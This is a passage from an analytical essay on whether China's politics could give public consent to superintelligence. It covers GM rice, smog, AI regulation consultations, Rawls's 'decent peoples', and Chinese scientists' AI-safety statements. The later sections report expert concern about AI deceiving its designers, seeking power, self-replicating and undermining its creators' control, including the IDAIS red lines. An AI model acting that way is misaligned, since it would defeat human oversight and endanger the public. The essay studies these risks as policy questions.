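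The government approved GM cotton in 1997 without visible opposition. *Global Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops Amid the Gene Edited Crop Boom* attributes the quick approval mainly to the lack of any worldwide controversy at the time. The share of urban consumers who thought GM food was unsafe then rose from 18% in 2010 to 45% in 2012. Pray traces the rise to a loss of trust in food regulators that began in 2008, when milk adulterated with the chemical melamine poisoned babies.

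Many of the stories that spread were false or unproven. Xiao and Kerr list claims that GM maize was lowering students' sperm counts and that the ministry's canteens avoided GM cooking oil. One story had a factual basis. In 2008, researchers fed a GM rice to Chinese schoolchildren to test it as a source of vitamin A. A 2014 documentary by the television host Cui Yongyuan probably helped sustain public fear of GM food. *From Mind to Mouth* credits the film with turning the public against GM food between 2002 and 2012, but that shift happened before the film came out.

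Cui and Shoemaker's *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (2018) reports a 2016 survey of 2,063 people from every mainland province. Of these, 11.9% supported GM food, 41.4% opposed it and 46.7% were neutral. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the respondents were not a random sample. They were all taking finance courses taught by Kai Cui, one of the researchers. Under a buy-in condition, the neutral answers would not count as support.

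People did not reject genetic modification in every form. When Cui and Shoemaker asked about GM medicines such as insulin, 46.8% of respondents were in favour and 12.8% were against.

Few respondents trusted experts, either. Only 23.2% said they believed biologists about GM food, and 11.7% accepted the ministry's assurance of safety as authoritative. The case resembles a situation the Statement on Superintelligence allows for, in which its scientific condition is met but its condition of public buy-in is not. The government waited even though it faced no elections. Cui and Shoemaker object that a modern society should not judge the safety of a food by referendum. They are right that a vote can't establish whether rice is poisonous, but people may still decide that they don't want a product whose regulators they distrust.

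### Was it really the public?

Public dislike was probably the main reason for the delay, but some of the opposition came from influential people. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* describes how scholars, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, and some politicians protested against the 2009 certificates. Most business managers also opposed GM food because they feared lower profits, according to Jin and colleagues. In Cui's sample, opposition was 51.6% among households earning more than a million yuan a year, compared with 34.2% among those earning less than 80,000. Officials also eat rice, so those in the winning coalition may have shared the public's fear as well as responded to it.

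Foreign influence is harder to judge. Jin and colleagues say that the government hesitated to be the first in the world to commercialise Bt rice. Greenpeace helped to publicise the experiment on schoolchildren. But many Chinese opponents of GM crops were hostile to foreigners, and some websites claimed that the crops were an American plot to take over China's food supply and weaken its army.

The government shut down some of those websites, according to Pray. This is fairly good evidence that public opinion mattered, because officials tried to silence critics of the rice and still didn't release it. Xiao and Kerr conclude more cautiously that campaigners "may have been effective" in influencing policy.

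The opposition to GM rice did one of buy-in's three possible jobs very well, because it slowed the technology for at least a decade. It also revealed how little people trusted food regulators, although officials learned much less from it about the rice itself. It never gave the public the power to authorise GM crops, as the government showed when it decided to go ahead with others.

### Beijing waited, then went ahead

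In 2016 the ministry published a plan to introduce GM crops in stages. Cotton, which people don't eat, came first, followed by maize and soybeans for animal feed and industry, and then staple foods such as rice. New safety certificates for maize and soybeans followed from 2019. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (2023), reported that the government had approved planting GM maize on about 267,000 hectares for the 2023 season, less than 1% of the country's maize area.

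GM planting then grew quickly. *China ramps up GM corn planting* (Chu and Cao, 2025) reported that the GM corn area would reach up to 3.3 million hectares in 2025, four to five times the 2024 area and about 7% of all maize. GM soybeans moved from pilot planting in 2021 to controlled nationwide adoption starting in 2024, according to *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* (Ma, 2026).

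The public had not clearly changed its mind about GM food. Chu and Cao still list public scepticism among the reasons for the slow rollout, alongside tight state controls and mixed trial results. In some regions, early GM maize yielded 10 to 20% less than expected, and nobody published the results. The government seems to have approved the crops mainly because it wanted the country to grow more of its own food. It had also spent years promoting GM food in state media and limiting attacks on its safety. Public opinion influenced the order and pace of the approvals, but the government decided when to end the delay.

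Even during the delay, the public had less control over the technology than it seemed. China kept importing GM soybeans and maize for animal feed. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *The Chinese public’s awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods*, found that about 60% of people did not know they were already buying or eating GM products. Companies told Pray that up to half of the maize in North China might be an illegal GM variety.

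More importantly for AI, the delay applied to growing and selling the rice, while the state kept paying for research. That was enough for people who didn't want to eat the rice, because it couldn't harm them while it stayed in a laboratory. A superintelligence could be dangerous before the public had a chance to refuse it. Unless the public can also stop the training, its ability to keep products off the market gives it much less power over superintelligence than the rice case suggests.

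### Smog and the readings on the embassy roof

The public wanted the government to act faster on air pollution. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began measuring fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. It posted the readings online every hour. The city published figures only for larger particles, which often made the air seem much cleaner than the embassy's readings did. In late 2011 the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his millions of followers on the social network Weibo whether the authorities should publish PM2.5 figures as well. Tens of thousands replied, nearly all in favour.

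Beijing began publishing hourly PM2.5 figures in January 2012, and a national standard followed within weeks. A year later, the US embassy's readings went past 500, the top of the American index. In September 2013, the central government adopted a clean-air plan that required the region around Beijing to cut PM2.5 by about 25% by 2017. It also barred most new coal-fired power stations around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Beijing's annual average fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017.

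The documentary *Under the Dome*, often the first thing people mention about this episode, came too late to explain the plan. Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released it online in February 2015. It drew well over 100 million views within days, and the new environment minister praised it. About a week after its release, censors had it removed from Chinese video sites. The government was willing to clean the air and publish the figures, but not to let an independent journalist lead a national discussion of who was to blame.

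Public anger, elite interest and foreign pressure all pushed in the same direction, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. China's leaders live in Beijing and breathe its air, and the plan suited their wish to close surplus steel and coal capacity. The United States mostly contributed its embassy's air readings, which Chinese officials objected to in 2012, but it was residents of Chinese cities who used them to demand cleaner air.

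The public mainly contributed by revealing a harm that officials had been understating. The public also helped slow the building of coal plants in the richest regions. The shift away from coal hurt some people who had not led the complaints. In the winter of 2017, villagers in Hebei went cold because officials had removed their coal stoves before the gas supply was ready.

Residents could compare the official air pollution figures with the smog they saw outside, and the US embassy published its own readings, which the Chinese government could not alter. People can't see the risks of AI in the same way, so they would depend much more on independently published safety results for Chinese models.

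### How China's leaders came to believe in climate change

Climate policy changed with much less help from the public. For years Chinese negotiators resisted binding limits on emissions, and some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Chan argues that the turning point was a four-year study involving twelve government agencies. The study, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply.

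The study did not change policy immediately. In 2007 President Hu Jintao was still saying that economic development came first for developing countries and that rich countries should lead on emissions. The conspiracy talk faded after 2011, when clean technology became a central part of the five-year plan. Chan leaves open whether censors contributed.

For AI, Chan infers that Chinese leaders will take large-scale risks seriously when they see them as a threat to China rather than a foreign demand, even if they don't believe that superintelligence is close. This seems right about what moves the leadership, and the claim that an AI slowdown is a Cold War plot clearly resembles the "low-carbon conspiracy". Foreign pressure helped somewhat on climate, since international science and negotiations had put the subject in front of Chinese officials for years. But it took a Chinese study of harm to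 China for them to treat it as their own concern.

Beijing does not yet seem to see AI's dangers that way. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that its more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. Beijing's view could change as Chinese laboratories take larger risks. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A serious accident at a Chinese company would be much harder to dismiss as an American problem than the break-in at Hugging Face.

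Being convinced of a danger also doesn't guarantee strong action. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding and Seligsohn, 2026) points out that China installs more wind and solar power each year than the rest of the world combined, but made only a modest new climate pledge and resisted stronger language at the last UN summit. When Al Gore presented his climate slides in Beijing in 2010, almost everyone in the audience asked what the solution was. Chinese officials warned about superintelligence would probably ask the same question, and "don't build it" is a harder answer to accept than solar panels.

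The climate case is awkward for those who think superintelligence should require public buy-in. If Chan is right, a few hundred experts and officials achieved more than a public campaign might have, which suggests that caution about superintelligence could also come from above. But the public never authorised the climate policy, and a leadership that adopts a policy on expert advice can also drop it without asking the public.

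### Delivery riders and the algorithm

Chinese people have also complained successfully about AI already in use, though on a much smaller scale. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how food-delivery apps kept shortening the time allowed for each trip, so riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid penalties. The article spread widely within a day. Ele.me, one of the two big platforms, responded by letting customers give their rider five or ten extra minutes, and many people accused it of shifting responsibility to the customer. Its rival Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway.

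In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets. National rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and they let users switch off personalised recommendations.

The outcry very likely explains the parts of the rules about workers. It explains the rest less well, because China's leaders already had their own reasons to rein in technology companies. They had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a giant payments company, in November 2020, and much of the rules' text is about keeping control over what people see online. Foreign pressure played little part. The public revealed a harm that regulators could fix without giving up anything they wanted.

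The rules did not slow the spread of algorithms, and they only partly solved the original problem. In late 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China began another campaign against algorithm abuses, which again covered delivery times that pushed riders to take risks.

### Robotaxis and the fear of losing work

Complaints about driverless taxis in Wuhan had even less effect. By the summer of 2024, the technology company Baidu was running several hundred of the taxis there, often at a fraction of the usual fare. A local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the number of driverless taxis, drivers said the cars were taking their livelihoods, and residents complained that they blocked traffic. The subject was among the most discussed in the country that July. Wuhan kept the service running, and in March 2025 a city regulation to promote self-driving vehicles took effect.

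The difference from GM rice is probably who was afraid. Everyone eats rice, including officials, and few shoppers saw how the GM kind would benefit them. Taxi drivers are a small part of Wuhan's population, while passengers got cheap rides and the city got a new industry. The risks of superintelligence would be as widely shared as those of GM rice, but people might first encounter it through benefits as obvious as a low fare.

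No wider backlash over jobs seems to have changed national AI policy in 2025 or 2026, though officials have noticed people's worries. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case in which a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after AI took over the job. The ruling protects some employees without restricting what AI developers build.

Some developers share the worry. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that went viral in September 2026. Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming within six months to a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training. He also cuts short a passage about a possible communist future because he fears the censors.

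Yet Liu wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, rather than slowed down, because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. His is only one post, but it spread because many readers recognised the feeling. If anger about jobs grew into a national movement in China, protesters might well demand a fairer share of powerful AI before they demanded less of it.

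## Can consultation without free elections make a decision legitimate?

Delivery riders and taxi drivers complained only after companies had put the technology on the streets. A government can also consult people before it decides, as China often does through public hearings, draft laws open to public comment, and congresses whose members pass on complaints. If such consultation can make a decision legitimate, an authoritarian state might be able to meet the public buy-in condition without holding free elections.

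The best-known argument that consultation can make a decision legitimate without free elections comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he says that liberal democracy is the better system, but that a society without free elections can still deserve respect as an equal if its rulers protect basic rights and listen to everyone.

### What Rawls asks of a decent people

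Rawls calls reasonably just democracies "liberal peoples". A "decent people" is not democratic but meets a minimum standard that liberal peoples should accept. An "outlaw state" fails the standard by waging aggressive war or violating human rights. A "benevolent absolutism" respects most human rights but also fails the standard, because its subjects have no meaningful part in political decisions.

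For Rawls, a decent people pursues its aims through diplomacy and trade, without aggression. Its laws protect basic human rights, which include the means of subsistence, freedom from slavery, personal property, some religious freedom and equal treatment of similar cases, but not the right to vote. The laws also follow a "common good idea of justice", which takes account of everyone's fundamental interests as that society understands them. Judges and officials must sincerely believe that the laws do this, and be willing to defend them in public.

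Finally, a decent people has a decent consultation hierarchy. Everyone belongs to a group, and each group has a representative body that includes some of its members. The rulers must weigh what each of these bodies tells them. People may dissent, and officials owe them a reply that addresses the substance of the objection. Dissenters who are still unhappy can object again if they explain why, and officials then owe them a fuller answer. Officials can't refuse to listen by claiming that dissenters are too ignorant to understand.

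Rawls imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but other religions flourish and their members can become senior army officers. Groups raise objections in assemblies, where the government has to answer them. Dissent has improved women's position, because judges agreed that the old rules did not fit the country's own idea of justice.

Suppose Kazanistan's rulers wanted to build superintelligence. They would have to hear from farmers, clerics, engineers and religious minorities, and give reasons for their decision. But they could still go ahead if every group objected, because consultation leaves the final decision to the rulers. Even a perfect Kazanistan could therefore make a decision that was legitimate by Rawls's standard but failed the buy-in condition, which requires people to agree.

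### Does this tolerate too much?

Many liberal critics think Rawls asks too little. In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, Teson (1995) responded to an earlier article by Rawls and called the theory it set out "too forgiving of serious forms of oppression". Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, points out that Rawls treats whole societies as moral agents with interests of their own. That matters for AI because someone who reads "China accepts the risk" can't tell which people in China accept it.

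The strongest objection is that consultation can leave dissenters having to complain through the hierarchy they are complaining about. In *International Toleration*, Tan (2005) imagines a woman in a decent society who objects to her subordinate position but can perhaps say so only through a male head of household or a religious leader. A Chinese worker who fears AI has a similar problem, since the only legal trade unions belong to a federation that the Party leads.

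Tan also thinks Rawls misapplies the liberal idea of toleration. A liberal state tolerates a church that gives women no say in its affairs, but not an attempt to run the state that way. Tan had already argued in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998) that a non-liberal society differs in important ways from a non-liberal group inside a liberal one. In *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone replies that a state can use its power to limit differences among its people without oppressing them.

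Joshua Cohen offers a stronger defence in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006). He believes justice requires democracy but denies that democracy is a human right, because a people can govern itself collectively without being democratic. A people governs itself in this way if its political process represents the different interests and opinions of those who must obey the laws, if everyone can dissent and appeal, and if the government publicly explains how its decisions serve the common good.

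Cohen thinks outsiders should not insist on democracy in a country that meets these conditions and where democratic ideas have little influence on the culture. Its people may have a duty to obey its laws even if the laws are not fully just, and it would be odd for foreigners to use force to overturn arrangements that its people ought to obey. Reasonable people also disagree about justice, and contempt from abroad causes resentment.

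Cohen's conditions are demanding, and he says governments commonly violate them, so his argument excuses far fewer autocracies than Teson might fear. It also concerns when foreigners should refrain from interfering. A country can be entitled to run its own affairs even if its people have not agreed to a particular risk its government takes.

### The case for choosing rulers on merit

Defenders of political meritocracy go further than Rawls, who thought democracy was the better system. They argue that choosing leaders for ability and character can work better than electing them.

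Daniel Bell's *The China Model* (2015) describes an ideal with democracy at the lowest level of government, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top. Villagers can judge a village head they know, but few people have the time or knowledge to judge a country's monetary policy. Elections also give politicians little reason to care about people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations. A leader who has passed examinations and then spent decades running counties and provinces has at least shown some competence, and can plan beyond the next election.

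This argument has some appeal in the case of superintelligence. Many of those at risk are foreigners, children or people not yet born, and a candidate who promised cheap AI next year might well beat one who promised caution.

Tongdong Bai makes a more moderate proposal in *Against Political Equality* (2019). He draws on the Confucian thinker Mencius, who held that rulers must serve the people and that the people can tell whether they are satisfied. But Bai doubts that the people know which policies would satisfy them. He would therefore combine a house elected by universal suffrage with a house chosen on merit, and keep the rule of law and freedom of speech. China has no freely elected national house, so his argument is partly a criticism of China's present system.

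It is also unclear how far China promotes its leaders on merit. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that officials who delivered strong economic growth rose higher in the Party's top ranks. Connections to senior leaders, education and collecting more revenue did help. Performance may matter more in lower posts. But being good at governing a province does not give an official any particular skill in judging whether an AI system will stay under control.

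The larger difficulty is that meritocracy is a theory of who decides well, while the buy-in condition is about whether people agree. A wise official might choose what an informed public would have chosen, but the public still wouldn't have agreed to it, just as a surgeon who chooses the operation a patient would have wanted still needs the patient's consent. Bell acknowledges that meritocracy has a legitimacy problem and suggests that a referendum could show whether people support the system. A government confident enough to hold that referendum could presumably also hold one on superintelligence.

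### How China does on aims, rights and courts

Tan remarks that no real country fully qualifies as decent, because Rawls was describing an ideal. His rough approximations, which do not include China, are the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia. However, the Gulf constitutions may not reflect what rulers' consultative councils can do in practice.

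China's record on aggression is disputed. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has gained most of its influence through trade. But it refuses to rule out force against Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory, and its coast guard has used water cannon on Philippine ships in the South China Sea. An international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights there in 2016, but China does not accept the ruling.

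China does well on the human right to subsistence, having lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. But in 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The government says it was fighting terrorism and providing job training. Rawls says a decent people can't persecute any religion, so if the UN office is even roughly right, China isn't a decent people in his sense, however well it consults everyone else.

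Party leaders say they pursue a common good, and many officials probably believe in it, but the leaders are less willing to defend it before a neutral judge. Chinese citizens can sue an agency over a particular decision, such as a fine or a demolition order, but they can't ask a court to strike down a national policy. In 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court called judicial independence an erroneous Western idea.

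### Who speaks for the public?

China's government says it already has something better than elections. Xi Jinping introduced the phrase that became "whole-process people's democracy" in 2019, at a neighbourhood centre in Shanghai that collects residents' views on draft laws. A 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, argues that a system isn't truly democratic if people wake up to vote and then go dormant. It says Chinese citizens take part all the time, through elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. The American record on AI rules suggests that this criticism of elections is partly fair.

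The main institutions for this are the people's congresses, of which China has about 40,000, with nearly 2.8 million delegates, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People's Congresses?* (2025). Voters directly elect only the township and county congresses, and each higher congress is elected by the one below it. Manion's *Authoritarian Parochialism* describes how Party-led committees vet the candidates and decide whose names appear on the ballot. Campaigning is forbidden, as are political organisations outside the Party. Someone who wanted to stand for a county congress to oppose superintelligence could not campaign on that position, and three rounds of indirect elections separate the county congresses from the National People's Congress.

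The Diplomat reports that delegates pass on local concerns about schools, health care, jobs and the environment, but keep quiet on sensitive subjects. Truex, in *Making Autocracy Work*, calls this "representation within bounds". The Party encourages delegates to reflect their constituents' needs on subjects that don't threaten it, which lets it deal with grievances without stirring up political activism.

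Complaints about a noisy data centre would probably fall within those bounds, and a request to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI might too. Superintelligence could be within them today, but delegates and survey respondents would probably stop speaking freely about it if Xi committed China to building it.

### The township that let residents choose

The most impressive Chinese consultation took place in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province. In 2005 its leaders had 30 proposed building projects that would cost 137 million yuan, but only about 40 million yuan to spend. They promised to fund whichever projects a random sample of residents ranked highest. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (2010), Fishkin, He and colleagues describe how they helped organise this "deliberative poll", which measures people's opinions before and after they study and discuss a subject.

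The organisers sampled 275 people, of whom 257 turned up. Participants received briefing papers with arguments for and against each project. They then spent a day discussing the projects in 16 small groups led by local teachers, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. At the end, 235 participants completed a confidential questionnaire, so nobody had to defend an unpopular choice in public.

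Participants shifted mostly towards projects that would help the whole township. Support rose for sewage treatment and fell for a town square meant to improve Zeguo's image. Opinion did not move towards the views that richer or better-educated participants had started with. The share of correct answers on four questions about the township rose from 31% to 42%, and the participants who knew most at the end accounted for much of the change in priorities.

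The local congress approved the results, and the government built all twelve top-ranked projects and none of the others. The Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had not expected residents to care so much about sewage. He ran a second poll in 2006. A third poll in Zeguo in 2008 covered the whole budget, and 75 of the 97 congress deputies watched it before adjusting the spending.

Zeguo passes the four tests of consent better than most decisions in democracies do. People were informed, could answer safely, had their answers counted and changed the outcome. Its main weakness was that the participants did not represent the whole township. Two thirds of them were men, because households chose which member to send. The organisers also drew the sample from household registration records, which probably left out most of the 120,000 migrants who made up half the township's population.

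China could run a similar poll on superintelligence fairly cheaply, with a few hundred people from across the country and experts from both sides. But officials in Zeguo wrote the list of projects, and residents could only rank them. A panel that could only rank three plans for building superintelligence could not reject all of them. The promise to obey the result also came from a local secretary who risked little more than having to build an unwanted road. The Politburo seems very unlikely to make the same promise about a technology it considered vital to national power.

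Jiang gave up some control because, he said, the process made the chosen projects more legitimate and easier to carry out, so that "we gain more power back". A nearby town faced riots after it gave land to chemical plants without asking anyone. ChinaFile's *China's Experiment with Deliberative Democracy* similarly presents hearings, suggestion boxes and questionnaires as a way for the Party to keep its legitimacy without universal suffrage.

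Fishkin and colleagues admit that such polls could delay democracy by making the existing system more acceptable. That is a weak reason to oppose local polls, since the residents of Zeguo still got the sewage works they wanted. The worry is more serious for superintelligence, because a government could consult people honestly about sewers and then use the credit it gained to claim their consent to superintelligence, which it had never asked them about.

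### Do officials have to answer?

Consultations on national laws attract far more participants. When the National People's Congress published a draft Labour Contract Law in March 2006, it received 191,849 comments within a month, most of them reportedly from workers. Foreign business groups lobbied against the draft, and the law passed in 2007 gave each side some of what it wanted. The draft would have required employers to get a union's agreement to large layoffs, while the final law only required them to explain the layoffs and listen to responses. But it still required written contracts and gave many long-serving workers a right to permanent ones.

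This is good evidence that public comment can affect an important law in China. It helped that the leadership already wanted to protect workers and needs to keep both workers and employers reasonably content.

Rawls would also expect officials to reply to individuals. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested when Chinese officials do this by sending 2,103 county governments online requests for help with welfare payments. About a third replied. Randomly chosen requests also threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, and these threats raised the reply rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Wu, who replicated the main analysis, notes that claiming to be a Party member made no significant difference.

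In a 2011 American experiment, only a little over half of state legislators answered an email asking how to register to vote, so a reply rate of one third is not as bad as it sounds. But the effect of the threats suggests that Chinese officials answer partly because they fear trouble, whereas officials in Kazanistan would owe a polite dissenter the same reply as an angry crowd. The request sent to Chinese officials was also about as harmless as a request can be, and a citizen who asked why the government was funding superintelligence would probably be less likely to get an answer.

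The experience of Lao Dongyan, the suspended law professor, shows that dissent can end badly for the critic even when the government has invited it. She criticised the online identity system in 2024, during the month when the government was accepting comments on it. Under Rawls's rules, officials would have owed her an answer. The system took effect in July 2025 and was officially voluntary.

### How comments changed the AI rules

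China has already consulted the public on AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI and allowed a month for comments. The final rules, published in July, were considerably looser.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Research and in-house use explicitly exempt |
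| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent it | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
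| Overuse and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |

Some of these changes were sensible, because nobody knew how to build a chatbot that was always accurate. But they also reflected the influence of technology companies and legal scholars, who had argued that the draft would hold Chinese AI back. Many of them could speak to officials directly. Users could only send comments by email or post, and two of the protections that mattered most to them were weakened. The final rules kept the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration explained the rules in a question-and-answer statement, but it did not publish the comments or reply to them individually.

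The research exemption matters most for superintelligence. A company that trained a dangerous system and kept it in the laboratory would fall outside these rules until it offered the system to the public.

The Cyberspace Administration took up protection for adults again on December 27, 2025, when it published draft rules on chatbots that act like humans and form emotional bonds with users. The draft dealt with addiction and other psychological harms. People could comment by email or post until January 25, according to AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services*. While comments were still open, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that much depended on whether the rules would cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports heated discussion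 among Chinese AI specialists and in independent media.

The authorities adopted the rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft interim measures*. The Cyberspace Administration issued them with the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had also published its 2023 draft alone and issued the final text with other ministries. This suggests that much of the bargaining after a draft comes out is between ministries, with public comments as one input.

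The authorities also issued AI ethics rules in March 2026, after MIIT invited comments on a draft in August 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health needs an expert review. So the public could comment on how the reviews should work, but experts would carry them out.

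All these consultations were about how companies should develop and run AI products. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the chatbot rules' aims as healthy development, national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. None of the drafts gave people a chance to say whether China should try to build superintelligence.

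### The people outside the hierarchy

Suppose China started protecting every religion, letting independent groups speak for workers and parents, and answering its critics. Suppose it also held an honest deliberative poll on superintelligence and promised to obey the result. Rawls and Cohen would then have a strong case that foreigners should respect how China governs itself.

That case would not cover the risk to everyone else. Suppose Kazanistan consults all its groups about a dam and they approve it, but the dam would drown a town across the border if it burst. The townspeople belong to none of the groups in Kazanistan's hierarchy, so nobody there speaks for them or owes them a reply. The consultation may settle whether Kazanistan's own farmers should lose their fields to the reservoir, but the groups consulted can't accept the danger on the town's behalf.

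Cohen's argument from obligation also applies only to a government's own citizens. Chinese citizens may have a duty to go along with the decisions of a government that represents them and answers their objections, but a farmer in Kenya has no such duty, although an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill her as easily as someone in Beijing. Respect for self-determination even counts in her favour, because a disaster caused abroad would end her country's ability to govern itself.

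Democracies have the same problem, since American voters could not accept the risk on Kenyans' behalf either. Anyone who thinks that all affected people should have a say will find both democratic and authoritarian procedures too narrow. Rawls's rules offer outsiders some support, because they require a decent people to respect the independence of other societies. He had war and conquest in mind, but it is hard to see how a government could respect another people's independence while knowingly risking their extinction without asking them.

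## Can Chinese scientists stand in for the Chinese public?

Few farmers in Kenya or China could judge whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. Some Chinese computer scientists could at least make a serious attempt, and several of the most eminent have signed international warnings about AI. A government that doesn't want to ask its people might argue that these scientists can answer on their behalf.

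### What the scientists have signed

Many of these warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western experts that began near Oxford in October 2023. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

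In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on five AI red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they are roughly as follows:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar ability, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
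- Power seeking: it should not try to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: it should not make it much easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- Cyberattacks: it should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself.
- Deception: it should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

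The signatories also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 24 signatories, about half of them from China, including the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

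In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed early-warning thresholds for models that might be close to a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would let governments forbid a developer to train such a model further until independent experts accepted its safety case. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was more urgent because its signatories thought some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

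The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI to launch cyberattacks or make pathogens. The text reprinted in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) mentions loss of control only briefly, as a future risk. Beijing can probably accept this focus more easily than limits on its own laboratories, since governments generally want to keep weapons from terrorists.

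The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan signed it, as did Zhipu under its newer name, Z.ai. Its examples of possible red lines include a ban on AI for mass surveillance, which is awkward for the Chinese government, but signatories did not have to endorse any particular example.

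The Beijing red lines do not forbid superintelligence. A laboratory could build a system far more capable than any human without crossing them if people approved each improvement and the system behaved well. The required "explicit human approval" could come from the Politburo or from an engineer. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines, and the company now reportedly wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

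The Statement on Superintelligence goes much further, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that both Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it. The Future of Life Institute also lists an AI company executive named Peng Zhang as a signatory. Zhipu's chief executive has the same name, but the institute's newsletter does not name the signatory's company.

MIRI also quotes these scientists individually. Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng said in China Daily that having people rate a model's answers, the usual way to teach it human values, will probably not work on a superintelligence. He hopes that a superintelligence could develop its own empathy and morality, so he seems to want a slower and safer route to it rather than a permanent ban.

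### Can they speak for people who didn't choose them?

In 1792 the politician Edmund Burke defended "virtual representation", in which someone speaks for people who did not elect him but whose interests and feelings he shares. British governments had earlier used a cruder version of the idea to claim that Parliament represented the American colonists, who could not vote in its elections. The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany replied that members of Parliament would not pay the taxes they imposed on America, and that those taxes might even lower their own.

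Chinese scientists can meet Dulany's objection on extinction because they share the risk with the public. Extinction would kill Yao and his students too, whereas Xiamen's officials could move a chemical plant to a poorer district. Scientists also understand the danger better than most voters anywhere, so they do well on the test of being informed.

Chinese scientists can reach leaders whom ordinary citizens cannot. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as key figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, a member of the Politburo, in July 2025.

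The same newsletter reports that another scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned in a public speech that AI in charge of its own training might develop in ways humans can't predict or control. It isn't publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, but its members at least heard from someone with that view.

This makes a decent case for giving the scientists' warnings extra weight in a country where the public can't easily voice its own. But shared interests justify speaking for others only where those interests are shared, and superintelligence involves much more than the risk of extinction.

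### Refusing on the public's behalf, and agreeing on it

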